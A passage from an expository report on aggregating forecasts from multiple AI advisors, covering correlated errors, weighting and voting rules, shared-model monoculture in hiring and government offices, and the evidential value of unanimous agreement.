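The second advisor's weight turns negative when *r* exceeds σ₁/σ₂. In the last row of the table, the second advisor tends to err in the same direction as the first, but by more. If the first estimates 100 missiles and the second 112, both are probably too high, and the best combined estimate is 96, below both. The second advisor adds nothing at a correlation of 0.5, but at 0.8 it is as useful as it would be if its errors were independent of the first's, provided the office knows the correlation.

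The office usually has to estimate the correlation from past cases. Suppose it has 20 cases and the true correlation is 0.5, so it should ignore the second advisor. Even if the office knows both standard deviations exactly, its estimate of the correlation could easily be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.77, which would put the second advisor's calculated weight between 0.18 and −0.28. A weight of 0.18 would make the combined variance 10% higher than ignoring the second advisor would, and a weight of −0.28 would make it 24% higher.

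Weights are least stable for advisors who are nearly identical. If two advisors' errors have a correlation of 0.95 and equal standard deviations, the best weights are one half each. If the second advisor's standard deviation is 10% larger, the best weights are 1.38 and −0.38. If it is 10% smaller, they are −0.45 and 1.45. A small error in estimating the standard deviations can therefore change which advisor gets the negative weight. For nine advisors, the office would have to estimate nine variances and 36 correlations, and an error in any of them affects all the weights. If it has few past cases, it may do better with equal weights, or with a compromise between equal weights and the calculated ones.

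### Learned weights on real forecasts

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested whether weights learned from past questions improve forecasts by language models. He asked 15 models for the probability that each of 254 statements from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, would turn out to be true. He used the 160 older statements to fit a logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight, and a small neural network, which can combine the forecasts in more complicated ways. He then tested both on the other 94 statements, whose outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended.

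The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Brier score on the 94 questions | Share on the correct side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 57.4% |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | – |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 60.6% |
| Plain average of the 15 models | 0.313 | 51.1% |

Always answering 50% would have beaten the plain average, the neural network and every individual model, and would have achieved about seven eighths of logistic regression's improvement over the plain average. Much of that improvement may therefore come from making less extreme forecasts. Logistic regression had a lower error than the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, which fits this explanation, because less extreme forecasts help most on the few questions where the average is confidently wrong.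 The learned weights did capture some information, since they ranked true statements above false ones 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain average.

Nine of the 15 weights were negative. Douven found that the size of a model's weight, ignoring its sign, had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the independence of the model's errors and −0.08 with its accuracy. He concludes that the regression uses differences in error patterns and does not simply pick out the best models. This agrees with the two-advisor example, but with only 15 models, a correlation at least as strong as 0.48 would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

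He also searched for a simple formula that imitated the neural network, and found one that uses only the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku 4.5's forecasts. It scored 0.243 on the 94 questions. However, its probabilities always stay between 27% and 73%, so its score too benefits from caution. The network it imitates had also been retrained on data that included 48 of those questions.

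The study's clearest lesson for an office is that a model's record can be misleading, because a model trained after a question was settled may remember the outcome (**training-data contamination**). All eleven models with enough questions to compare were more accurate on questions settled before their training data ended than on those settled after, by 5 to 26 percentage points. On the 208 questions in the main dataset, the average forecast of the five small models had a Brier score 35.8% higher than that of the ten larger ones. On the 94 later questions, the gap was 8.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second on the main dataset but ninth on the later questions, while the small Llama 3.1 8B moved from fourteenth to sixth.

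If the office fitted its weights to well-known past disputes, it might favor models that had memorized the outcomes. Douven's weights have this weakness, because he had to learn them from the older questions. He leaves open whether they would stay the same if he learned them from uncontaminated questions.

### Choosing a panel by mutual information

Another option is to give advisors no explicit weights but choose them so that their answers complement one another. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. For correlated models, they propose a method based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the models' answers reduces uncertainty about the correct one:

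1. Collect every model's answers to past questions whose correct answers are known.
2. Start with the model whose answers carry the most information about the correct ones.
3. Add the model whose answers carry the most further information, given the answers of the models already chosen.
4. Repeat the third step until the panel reaches the chosen size.

One way to combine the advisors' answers is to look up their pattern of votes in past data and choose whichever answer was more often correct when that pattern occurred.

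On the medical questions described earlier, a panel of five chosen in this way was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The best single model was wrong about 16.9% of the time, so adding the next four most accurate models did not reduce the error rate. Four of the five most accurate models came from OpenAI. In the run that Turkmen and colleagues describe in detail, their method chose two OpenAI models and one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google.

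Another rule penalised models for overlapping answers without considering how their errors were related. It chose several weak models, including two that were right only 66% or 67% of the time, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

The method needs a lot of data. On a second set of questions, from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the error rate was 14.1% with six models but about 17.1% with all thirteen. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 patterns, and Turkmen and colleagues had 8,000 questions from which to learn which answer each pattern indicated. Many patterns were therefore rare or missing. With 100 past cases, the office could hardly use this method for more than three or four advisors.

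### Learning from agreement when the answers are unknown

Several methods try to estimate advisors' accuracy without known answers. The best known is Dawid and Skene's, which alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating each advisor's error rates. It starts by provisionally treating the majority's answer to each question as correct, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing.

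The method assumes that advisors err independently once the correct answer is fixed. Suppose a panel has three copies of a model that is right 70% of the time and two independent advisors who are each right 80% of the time. The copies are a majority, so their answers become the provisional answers. The copies then seem always right, and the better advisors seem right only 62% of the time. Further rounds change nothing, and the panel is right 70% of the time. If the office knew about the copies and counted their answer once, the majority would be right 86.4% of the time.

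Less extreme correlation distorts the estimates too. If three equally accurate advisors each agree with one another 58% of the time, independence implies that they are right 70% of the time. If advisors with that same 70% accuracy have errors with a correlation of 0.3, they agree 70.6% of the time, and assuming independence makes them seem 82% accurate.

Ai and colleagues estimate accuracies from agreement in a similar way and insert them into the formula for independent votes. With four strong models, this raised accuracy over a majority vote by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points on three datasets. The method may have worked because even inaccurate estimates can produce weights that rank the advisors in roughly the right order.

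**Confounder-aware aggregation**, which Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, propose, tries to separate quality from other influences that many judges share. A confounder here is something that affects several judges' scores but isn't the quality they are meant to measure, such as the length of an answer. The main version has four steps:

1. Give many items to many judges, and calculate how the judges' scores vary together.
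2. Separate this pattern into direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many judges at once.
3. Decide which hidden factor is quality. By default, it is the one that accounts for the most shared variation.
4. Weight the judges' scores by how strongly each responds to that factor.

A second version, for yes-or-no judgments and preferences, sorts judges into three groups that are roughly independent given the hidden factors. It then uses how scores from all three groups vary together to tell the factors apart.

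Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with panels of 11 to 20 small models. These are some of their results for classification and preference tasks:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | CARE, main version | CARE, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
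| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid and Skene's method did better than a majority vote on three of the six datasets and worse on the other three, by 15 points on two of those. The second version of CARE beat the majority vote on all six, but the main version did worse than the majority vote on three.

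In a collection of peer reviews, one hidden factor that the main version set aside had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, so the method may have removed a shared preference for long reviews. In another test, every answer was wrong and consisted of a phrase such as "Thought process:". The majority accepted these answers as correct 67% of the time, and the second version of CARE never did. But a method that rejected every answer would also have had a perfect score on this test.

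The third step depends on an assumption that the office may not be able to justify. If the same photographs influence every advisor, the strongest shared factor is what the photographs suggest, whether or not it is true. As an alternative, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of cases with known answers, which can help identify the right factor. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes a more modest correction, CorrFilter, which gives less credit to agreement between judges whose errors are correlated and doesn't try to identify quality.

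### Requiring more than a majority

An office could also leave the votes unweighted and change how many it requires. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2009), in *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes*, show that some voting threshold makes the probability of a correct verdict independent of the correlation. They assume that all members are equally accurate and all pairs equally correlated. If there is also no correlation beyond the pairwise kind, a formula in Kaniovski (2013), in *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications to Voting Theory*, puts this threshold at

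$$k = 1 + p(n-1)$$

For eleven of the office's advisors, *k* is 8. Suppose the office reaches a verdict only if at least eight of them give the same answer, and otherwise leaves the question open.

| Error correlation φ | Simple majority correct | Correct verdict, 8 of 11 | Wrong verdict, 8 of 11 | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% | 57.0% | 0.4% | 42.6% |
| 0.1 | 80.9% | 57.0% | 2.4% | 40.6% |
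| 0.2 | 69.5% | 57.0% | 4.4% | 38.6% |

Correlation makes lopsided votes more common. At this threshold, it adds exactly as many correct votes of eight or more as it removes. To set the threshold, the office therefore needs to know its advisors' accuracy but not their correlation.

The panel reaches fewer correct verdicts with the robust threshold than with a simple majority, even at the highest correlation the formula allows for this panel. The rate of correct verdicts stays constant as correlation rises, but wrong verdicts become about ten times as common when φ rises from 0 to 0.2. Kaniovski recommends the robust threshold only if limiting the effect of correlation matters more than accuracy. *A note on the probability of at least k successes* describes the threshold's advantage as predictability, because a designer can calculate the system's reliability as though its parts were independent.

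### The "surprisingly popular" answer

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that can select a minority's answer without any record of past accuracy. Each member answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. The rule selects the answer that is more common than the members predicted. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec explains that asking for confidence ratings is not enough, because people are often as confident in a wrong answer as in a right one.

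Suppose seven of ten human analysts have seen only the photographs and say there is no breach. They expect 10% of the group to disagree with them. The other three know about the tunnels and say there is a breach, but they know that few colleagues have this information, so they expect only 20% of the group to agree with them. On average, the ten analysts predict that 13% of the group will say "breach", but 30% do, so the rule chooses "breach". The rule works here because the better-informed analysts understand why the others are wrong, and the others don't suspect that they are missing anything.

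Language models may not differ in this way, and the surprisingly popular rule has underperformed in tests with them. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, four models judged 871 code-review items. The rule and every related rule tested were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. A smaller test with 150 questions from three benchmarks showed the same pattern.

Ai and colleagues show that the rule can also fail when advisors err independently. They replace each advisor's prediction with an estimate based on how often the advisors' answers match. Suppose two advisors are always right and two toss coins. If both coin-tossers give the wrong answer, the vote is tied two to two. The rule then picks the coin-tossers' answer, because the perfect advisors' agreement was predictable and the coin-tossers' agreement was not. The rule is right 75% of the time overall, compared with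 87.5% for a majority vote with random tie-breaking.

Ai and colleagues therefore propose an inverse rule, which uses the prediction that would follow if each member had given a different answer. It gets every question right in this example, and in their tests with four strong models it scored 0.5 to 1.1 points higher than a majority vote.

Broader evidence suggests that polling methods have limited value where nobody can check the answers. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested such methods on five benchmarks. Even with 25 times as much compute, the methods were not consistently more accurate than asking once.

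### When the right answer is in the minority

A simple majority always rejects a minority's answer. Most of the other methods can accept it, under different conditions:

| Method | Known answers needed | When a minority can win |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weights | Enough to measure accuracy | Its members are much more accurate |
| Weights that allow for correlation | Enough to measure accuracy and correlations | Its members are more accurate or their errors overlap less |
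| Lookup of vote patterns | Many | The minority was usually right when this pattern occurred before |
| Dawid and Skene | None | Its members seem more accurate, judging by agreement on other questions |
| Confounder-aware aggregation | None, or a small set | Its members respond more strongly to the factor identified as quality |
| Correlation-robust threshold | Enough to measure accuracy | Never, but the panel may give no verdict |
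| Surprisingly popular | None | Its answer is more common than members predicted |

Ai and colleagues tested this on MMLU questions where at least two of four models had chosen the same wrong option. The correct answer could then have at most two votes, so a majority vote could be right only by winning a tie. It was right on 17.2% of these questions, while a vote weighted by estimated accuracy was right on 24.8%.

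Contrary to what Manrique and colleagues claim, the failure of a simple majority on the Colombian law questions does not show that every rule that operates without known answers would fail. Several of the rules above can overturn a majority, but only if something distinguishes a correct minority from an incorrect one, such as its record, its pattern of agreement or its predictions about the other advisors.

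No method can recover the truth from the members' responses if those responses don't depend on it. Suppose the advisors give the same answers and predictions whether the tunnels are empty or full of missiles. Any rule that uses only those responses will reach the same conclusion in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the probability that all the models agree on one wrong answer the "shared-error floor", because no measure of agreement can detect such errors.

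Records of past cases could justify reversing a unanimous vote, but only if similar votes had usually been wrong. In the earlier example of shared evidence, unanimous votes are right 90% of the time, so the best rule accepts them all.

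## When many decision-makers use the same model

When one office combines several advisors' answers, correlated errors make its decision less accurate. When many institutions make separate decisions using the same model, correlation makes them more likely to all be wrong at once. If ten offices follow a model that is right 70% of the time, each office is right 70% of the time, but all ten are wrong together on 30% of questions. With independent advisors of the same accuracy, all ten would be wrong together on about six questions in a million.

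Reducing correlation within a panel does not reduce correlation between institutions. If each office replaced its own advisor with the same panel of nine varied models, each decision would probably become more accurate, but the offices would now all make the same mistakes.

Most research on algorithmic monoculture is about hiring, where firms compete for the same applicants. Some of its conclusions depend on that competition, so not all of them apply to government offices.

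### Two firms and one pool of candidates

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a more accurate shared algorithm can lead firms to hire worse people. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a value, which is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. Hiring then proceeds in four steps:

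1. Each firm decides whether to rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same list.
2. Chance decides which firm hires first.
3. That firm hires the top candidate on its list.
4. The other firm hires the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

Suppose two firms hire from a pool that contains one star and many ordinary candidates, and a firm gains only if it hires the star. Each firm's own ranking puts the star first 60% of the time and far down the list otherwise. The shared ranking puts the star first 70% of the time and second 10% of the time. All three rankings err independently.

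If both firms use their own rankings, the firm that hires first gets the star 60% of the time. The second firm gets the star if the first firm misses the star and the second doesn't, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. Each firm is equally likely to go first, so its overall chance is the average, 42%. If both use the shared ranking, the chances are 70% for the first firm and 10% for the second, which average 40%. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the star in all four cases.

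| The firm uses | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 42% | 39% |
| The shared ranking | 49% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each has a 40% chance instead of 42%. A firm with a separate ranking may spot a star that its rival missed, while a firm with the same ranking can only take the next name on it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow all the traffic.

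The two firms together would do best if only one of them used the shared ranking. One or the other would then hire the star 88% of the time, compared with 84% if both used their own rankings and 80% if both used the shared one. This arrangement wouldn't last, because the firm using its own ranking could raise its chance of hiring the star from 39% to 40% by switching to the shared one.

Sharing does harm here only because the shared ranking is slightly better than the firms' own. If the shared ranking still puts the star second 10% of the time, both firms adopt it and end up worse off only when it puts the star first about 69% to 74% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking prefers its own. Above it, both firms gain from sharing.

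### The conditions of the theorem

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem applies to rankings whose accuracy can vary smoothly, up to a perfect ordering. Greater accuracy must improve the top choice on average, and must not make the best remaining choice worse after some candidates have gone. The theorem also needs two conditions about competition:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on that list.
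- The firm that hires second does better, on average, if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that each firm prefers to its own, whatever the other firm does. Yet the two hires would be worth more in total if both firms used their own rankings than if both used the shared one.

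The proof starts with a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking. If the shared ranking is only as accurate as the firm's own, the first condition implies that the firm prefers its own. If the shared ranking is nearly perfect, the firm prefers to share. At some accuracy in between, it is indifferent. In the example, this happens when the shared ranking puts the star first 68.75% of the time, which gives the firm a 39.4% chance of the star either way. If the rival then goes back to its own, less accurate ranking, the second condition implies that the firm does better than before (42% in the example). Two firms with their own rankings therefore do better than two that share. This remains true if the shared ranking becomes very slightly more accurate, but both firms then strictly prefer to use the shared ranking.

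Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model where a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. When rankings come from adding normally distributed noise to each candidate's value, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the conditions only for three candidates. With 15 candidates and a different noise distribution, they found a case in which a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. In Plackett-Luce, another common model, sharing a ranking is no better or worse than using separate, equally accurate ones.

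### How large the loss can be

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are small. In one with three candidates, sharing a model lowered the total value of the hires by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average hire was worth 0.551 with sharing and 0.552 without, on a scale from 0 to 1. But if a bad hire can cost a firm more than the hire brings in, sharing can turn an overall gain into a loss.

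*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a general limit on the loss for cases in which no hire has a negative value. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) For any number of firms and sources, when no firm can gain by changing its source of advice, the hires are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible choice of sources. In the star example, the total is 80%, compared with 88% under the best choice, so the loss is far smaller than the limit allows.

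The proof compares the firms' actual hires with the best set, meaning the hires they would make under the best choice of sources. If the candidates in the best set whom other firms hire early account for at least half its value, then the actual hires are worth at least half as much as the best set, because they include those candidates. Otherwise, more than half the value lies in candidates who are still available when their firm's turn comes. The firms could then get at least that much by switching, one at a time, to the sources they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm can gain by switching, their actual hires must already be worth that much.

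Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture is "not that bad" in this setting. Their result requires every source to be at least as likely to rank the better of two candidates ahead as behind, wherever the other candidates are ranked. A source that consistently undervalues some kind of good candidate breaks this condition, and resembles an advisor facing a misleading question. They prove a weaker limit on the loss for mild violations, but show that the loss has no limit if violations can be arbitrarily severe. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the shared blind spots that make monoculture worrying.

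### Failing the same person everywhere

The total value of the hires doesn't show whether the same applicants are turned away by mistake again and again. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this by dividing the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected under independence:

$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k}\Pr(\text{system } i \text{ fails})}$$

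*H* is 1 when joint failures are as common as independence predicts. For two of the office's advisors with an error correlation of 0.3, *H* is 1.7.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems with shared components have a higher *H*. Using credit and census records, they trained models for different tasks, such as predicting a person's employment and health insurance. They trained one group of models on records of the same people, and each model in a second group on different people drawn from the same population. Training on the same people generally produced a higher *H*, but error rates were almost identical, so checking each model's accuracy would have missed the difference. The effect wasn't consistent in every test, and it faded as the training sets grew.

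Classifiers trained from scratch had the highest *H*, although Bommasani and colleagues had expected classifiers built on a common large pretrained image model to fail the same people more often. Among classifiers that shared a pretrained model, *H* was highest when the developers left that model unchanged and trained only a final layer. These classifiers performed different tasks, such as detecting earrings and necklaces, so the results are weak evidence about institutions that ask one model the same question.

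*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three commercial systems on each of eleven datasets, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The table gives four examples, with *H* calculated from the published, rounded error rates.

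| Dataset and task | Error rates of the three systems | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, observed | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, sentiment | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| DIGIT, spoken commands | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| WAIMAI, sentiment | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| FLUENT, spoken commands | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1% | about 260 |

A high *H* doesn't mean that joint failures are common. FLUENT has the fewest joint failures in the table but by far the highest *H*, because its systems are so accurate that independence predicts almost no joint failures. An institution should therefore look at the observed rate of joint failure as well as *H*.

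The baseline for *H* also makes all cases equally hard, so the dispute over null models applies to it. Toups and colleagues chose this baseline deliberately, arguing that a case that is hard for one kind of model can be easy for another kind or for a person.

They also found that improving one system seldom helped the people whom every system had failed. When a system improved, only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both of the others got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. Amazon's sentiment system corrected 303 of its errors on the WAIMAI dataset between 2020 and 2021, and at least one of the other two systems had already been right in every one of those cases.

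Replacing people with models doesn't necessarily make joint failures more common. Toups and colleagues compared skin diagnoses and found that dermatologists' outcomes were even more alike than the models'. However, the models' outcomes were more alike on images of darker skin than on lighter skin, while the dermatologists' outcomes showed no such difference.

### Twenty firms reading the same résumés

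Kim and colleagues used the résumé ratings described earlier to simulate a job market. Each firm had the same job description and interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. With 20 firms using different language models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had picked its quarter independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none.

Random selection ignores merit, so the comparison with 0.3% needs care. Twenty perfect judges of the same job would all interview the same quarter of applicants, leaving 75% without an interview. Some of the 20% may therefore be people whom every firm was right to reject. If all 20 firms used one model, 75% would also get no interview, so using different models gave many more applicants at least one. Limiting the firms to one company's models, or to the latest model from each company, raised the exclusion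 rate only somewhat.

This simulation covers interviews rather than hiring, and firms can interview as many of the same people as they like. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which 30 firms each had one job to fill from 60 applicants. Among the markets that used language models, firms that all shared a single model were worst at hiring the applicants whom human raters scored highest. Firms did best when they used the latest models. These were more correlated than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed their lack of diversity.

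### What applicants can gain

Employers' use of the same model doesn't necessarily leave more people without jobs. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) modelled many firms with a fixed number of openings and more applicants than jobs. Each firm sees a noisy estimate of an applicant's value and makes an offer if it is above a cutoff. Applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cutoffs adjust until the openings are filled. With 500 openings, 500 people get jobs whether or not the firms share their estimates.

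If the firms share one estimate, an applicant who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. If the estimates are independent, an applicant needs only one high estimate to get an offer, but that offer may come from a firm they like less.

Firms do better with independent estimates. As the number of firms grows, they hire almost exclusively the best applicants, as long as very large errors in the estimates are rare enough. The highest estimate of an applicant's value becomes a reliable guide to that value, even though each firm sees only its own estimate. Sharing an estimate therefore hurts some strong applicants, who may be rejected by every firm when they would almost certainly have found a job under independent estimates.

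Sharing a model also reduces the advantage of sending many applications. Peng and Garg consider this important because wealthier students often apply to more colleges. In Kim and colleagues' simulated market, applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms ranked applicants independently at random, but only about twice as likely when the firms shared a model.

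In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that, because the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture is less problematic than its critics suppose. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) If two firms each hire one of three candidates and all rankings are equally likely, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out, whether or not the firms share a ranking. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that an interview is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job, so they would give little weight to Kim and colleagues' 20%.

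They take the loss of information more seriously. Separate algorithms can find good candidates whom one algorithm would miss, and can learn more by trying different kinds of candidate. They reply that all firms could share an ensemble, a single system that combines the separate algorithms and could hire at least as well as those algorithms. They are unsure whether building one is practical. Someone would still have to maintain the different algorithms that go into it.

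### Training models that fail separately

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. If a training run has a 30% chance of producing a model that fails a particular person, three models trained on separate samples will all fail that person 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Whether three models trained on the same sample can do as well depends on where the errors come from.

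Some errors come from random choices during training, such as a model's starting values. Retraining with new random choices can produce a model that judges the person correctly. Other errors come from the sample itself. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that a model can recognise as qualified only if it has seen an example. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from the group, and models trained on such a sample may all reject its members. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in cases like this, no training method can replace the extra data.

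They also prove that retraining on the same sample works if the learning method is replicable. A replicable method usually produces the same model from different samples when its random choices stay the same. The sample therefore has little influence on the errors, which must come mostly from the random choices. Retraining with new random choices gives each model a new chance of being right.

These are mathematical results, and Cohen and colleagues did not test them on language models. Their analysis also measures errors against correct labels in the training data, so it doesn't show how to remove a false claim that many texts repeat.

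### Whether people pick up the models' errors

An office that consults a shared model may still have experienced staff who can disagree with it. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs that human forecasters had adopted language models' errors. He first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 already-settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77.

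That correlation exaggerates how much the models share mistakes. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would therefore have identical errors. If they instead chose their probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around 50%, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86 on questions where half the events happened. All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

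Spiro then compared the Metaculus crowd's last forecast before November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, with its first after 1 February 2023, on 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch. The crowd had moved towards both the models' forecasts and the truth. After allowing for the movement towards the truth, the crowd had moved an estimated 2.3% of the way towards the models, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, so it can't rule out a small influence.

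AI models were also unlikely to have much influence on these forecasters. The Metaculus crowd was much more accurate than any of the models, so forecasters had little reason to defer to them. None of the three models had been released by February 2023, so forecasters could have consulted only earlier ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about staff who use current models every day.

In a third test, Spiro compared the kinds of question on which people and models were biased. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. He takes this as a sign that the models learned existing human biases, but five subjects are too few to establish it. If he is right, a human reviewer might already share the model's mistake.

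### From hiring to government offices

None of these studies examined government offices, so any conclusion about the treaty question is an inference from the hiring models, and much of the hiring research doesn't apply. The loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model has no direct counterpart, because two offices can both reach the right answer, while two firms can't hire the same candidate. The reassurance that a fixed number of people get jobs doesn't apply either, because the number of offices that can be wrong isn't fixed.

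Sharing a model still makes errors coincide. Suppose one office uses an AI advisor to decide whether there has been a breach, and a second office reviews the decision by asking its own advisor. Each advisor is right 70% of the time. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions.

| | Independent advisors | Error correlation 0.3 | Same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First office wrong | 300 | 300 | 300 |
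| Error that the reviewer disputes | 210 | 147 | 0 |
| Error that the reviewer repeats | 90 | 153 | 300 |
| Correct answer that the reviewer disputes | 210 | 147 | 0 |

The expected number of errors is the same for each office in every column. But if both offices use the same model and it answers consistently, the review never catches an error. It also never raises a false objection, so the process would look smoother than before.

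Each office could still have a good reason to adopt the shared model. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and the offices' own advisors are right 70% of the time and err independently. An office that cares only about its own accuracy would switch. If both offices switch, errors get past review on 25% of questions, up from 9%. If only the first office switches, the rate falls to 7.5%. As in the hiring example, the result is best when one office uses the shared model and the other keeps its own advisor.

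The effect of shared errors depends on how the offices' decisions combine. If ten offices handle unrelated cases and the harm from each mistake adds up, sharing a model doesn't change the expected harm, but the mistakes are more likely to happen together. If one correct office is enough to prevent a disaster, sharing a model removes most of the protection. Sharing can help if one mistaken office is enough to cause a disaster. For example, when there has been no breach, ten independent offices that each have a 30% chance of a false alarm will raise at least one 97% of the time, compared with 30% for ten offices using the same model.

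A shared model may also be easier to correct. Hedden and Raghavan point out that bias in a single hiring algorithm is easier to detect and remove than bias that arises from many algorithms interacting. A government could likewise fix a known fault for all its offices with one correction. It would have to find the fault by testing the model against cases with known answers or against a different source, because the offices would no longer disagree when the model was wrong.

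## How much agreement among AI advisors is worth

When all nine of the office's advisors give the same answer, the office needs to know how likely they are to be right. Bayes' theorem is easiest to use here in terms of odds. Let *R* mean that the panel's answer is right, *W* that it is wrong, and *E* some new observation, such as another advisor's answer. Then

$$\frac{P(R\mid E)}{P(W\mid E)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(W)}\times\frac{P(E\mid R)}{P(E\mid W)}$$

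The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the observation is equally probable whether the panel is right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Suppose again that the office's evidence is misleading on 10% of questions, and that each advisor has a 0.75 probability of interpreting it as the ideal observer would. If a breach and no breach are equally likely beforehand, these are the odds that a unanimous answer is right:

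| Advisors, all agreeing | Shared evidence | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 4.6 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 6.8 to 1 | 12.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 8.7 to 1 | 69 to 1 |
| 9 | 9.0 to 1 | 2,050 to 1 |
| 10 | 9.0 to 1 | 4,784 to 1 |

Each independent advisor who agrees multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 7/3. When advisors share evidence, the first few provide nearly all the benefit, and the odds never exceed 9 to 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found similar odds, 10 to 1, for unanimous answers from a real panel.

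Nine identical votes leave almost no doubt about what the photographs suggest. A tenth advisor who sees the same photographs will agree with probability 0.75, whether or not the photographs are misleading. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.75/0.75 if the tenth advisor agrees and 0.25/0.25 if it disagrees. Both equal 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1.

Suppose the office consults a source that is right 70% of the time and does not share the misleading cause. This source agrees with the panel 70% of the time when the panel is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement raises the odds that the panel is right from 9 to 1 to 21 to 1 (9 × 7/3), a probability of 95.5%. Disagreement lowers them to about 3.9 to 1 (9 × 3/7), or 79%.

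The check will disagree with a unanimous panel about a third of the time, usually because the check is wrong. The office should still favour the panel's answer in those cases, unless the check is more than 90% accurate, but the disagreement shows which answers need more work. If the office acts only when it is at least 95% sure, it can never act on the panel's vote alone, but it can act on the roughly two thirds of unanimous answers that the check confirms.

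If one case in ten involves a breach, a unanimous vote for a breach raises the probability of one to only 50%, as in the earlier example. If the check also indicates a breach, the probability rises to 70%.

### What makes a check independent

The value of a check depends on how often it is right when the panel is wrong. The table compares four possible checks on the nine unanimous advisors.

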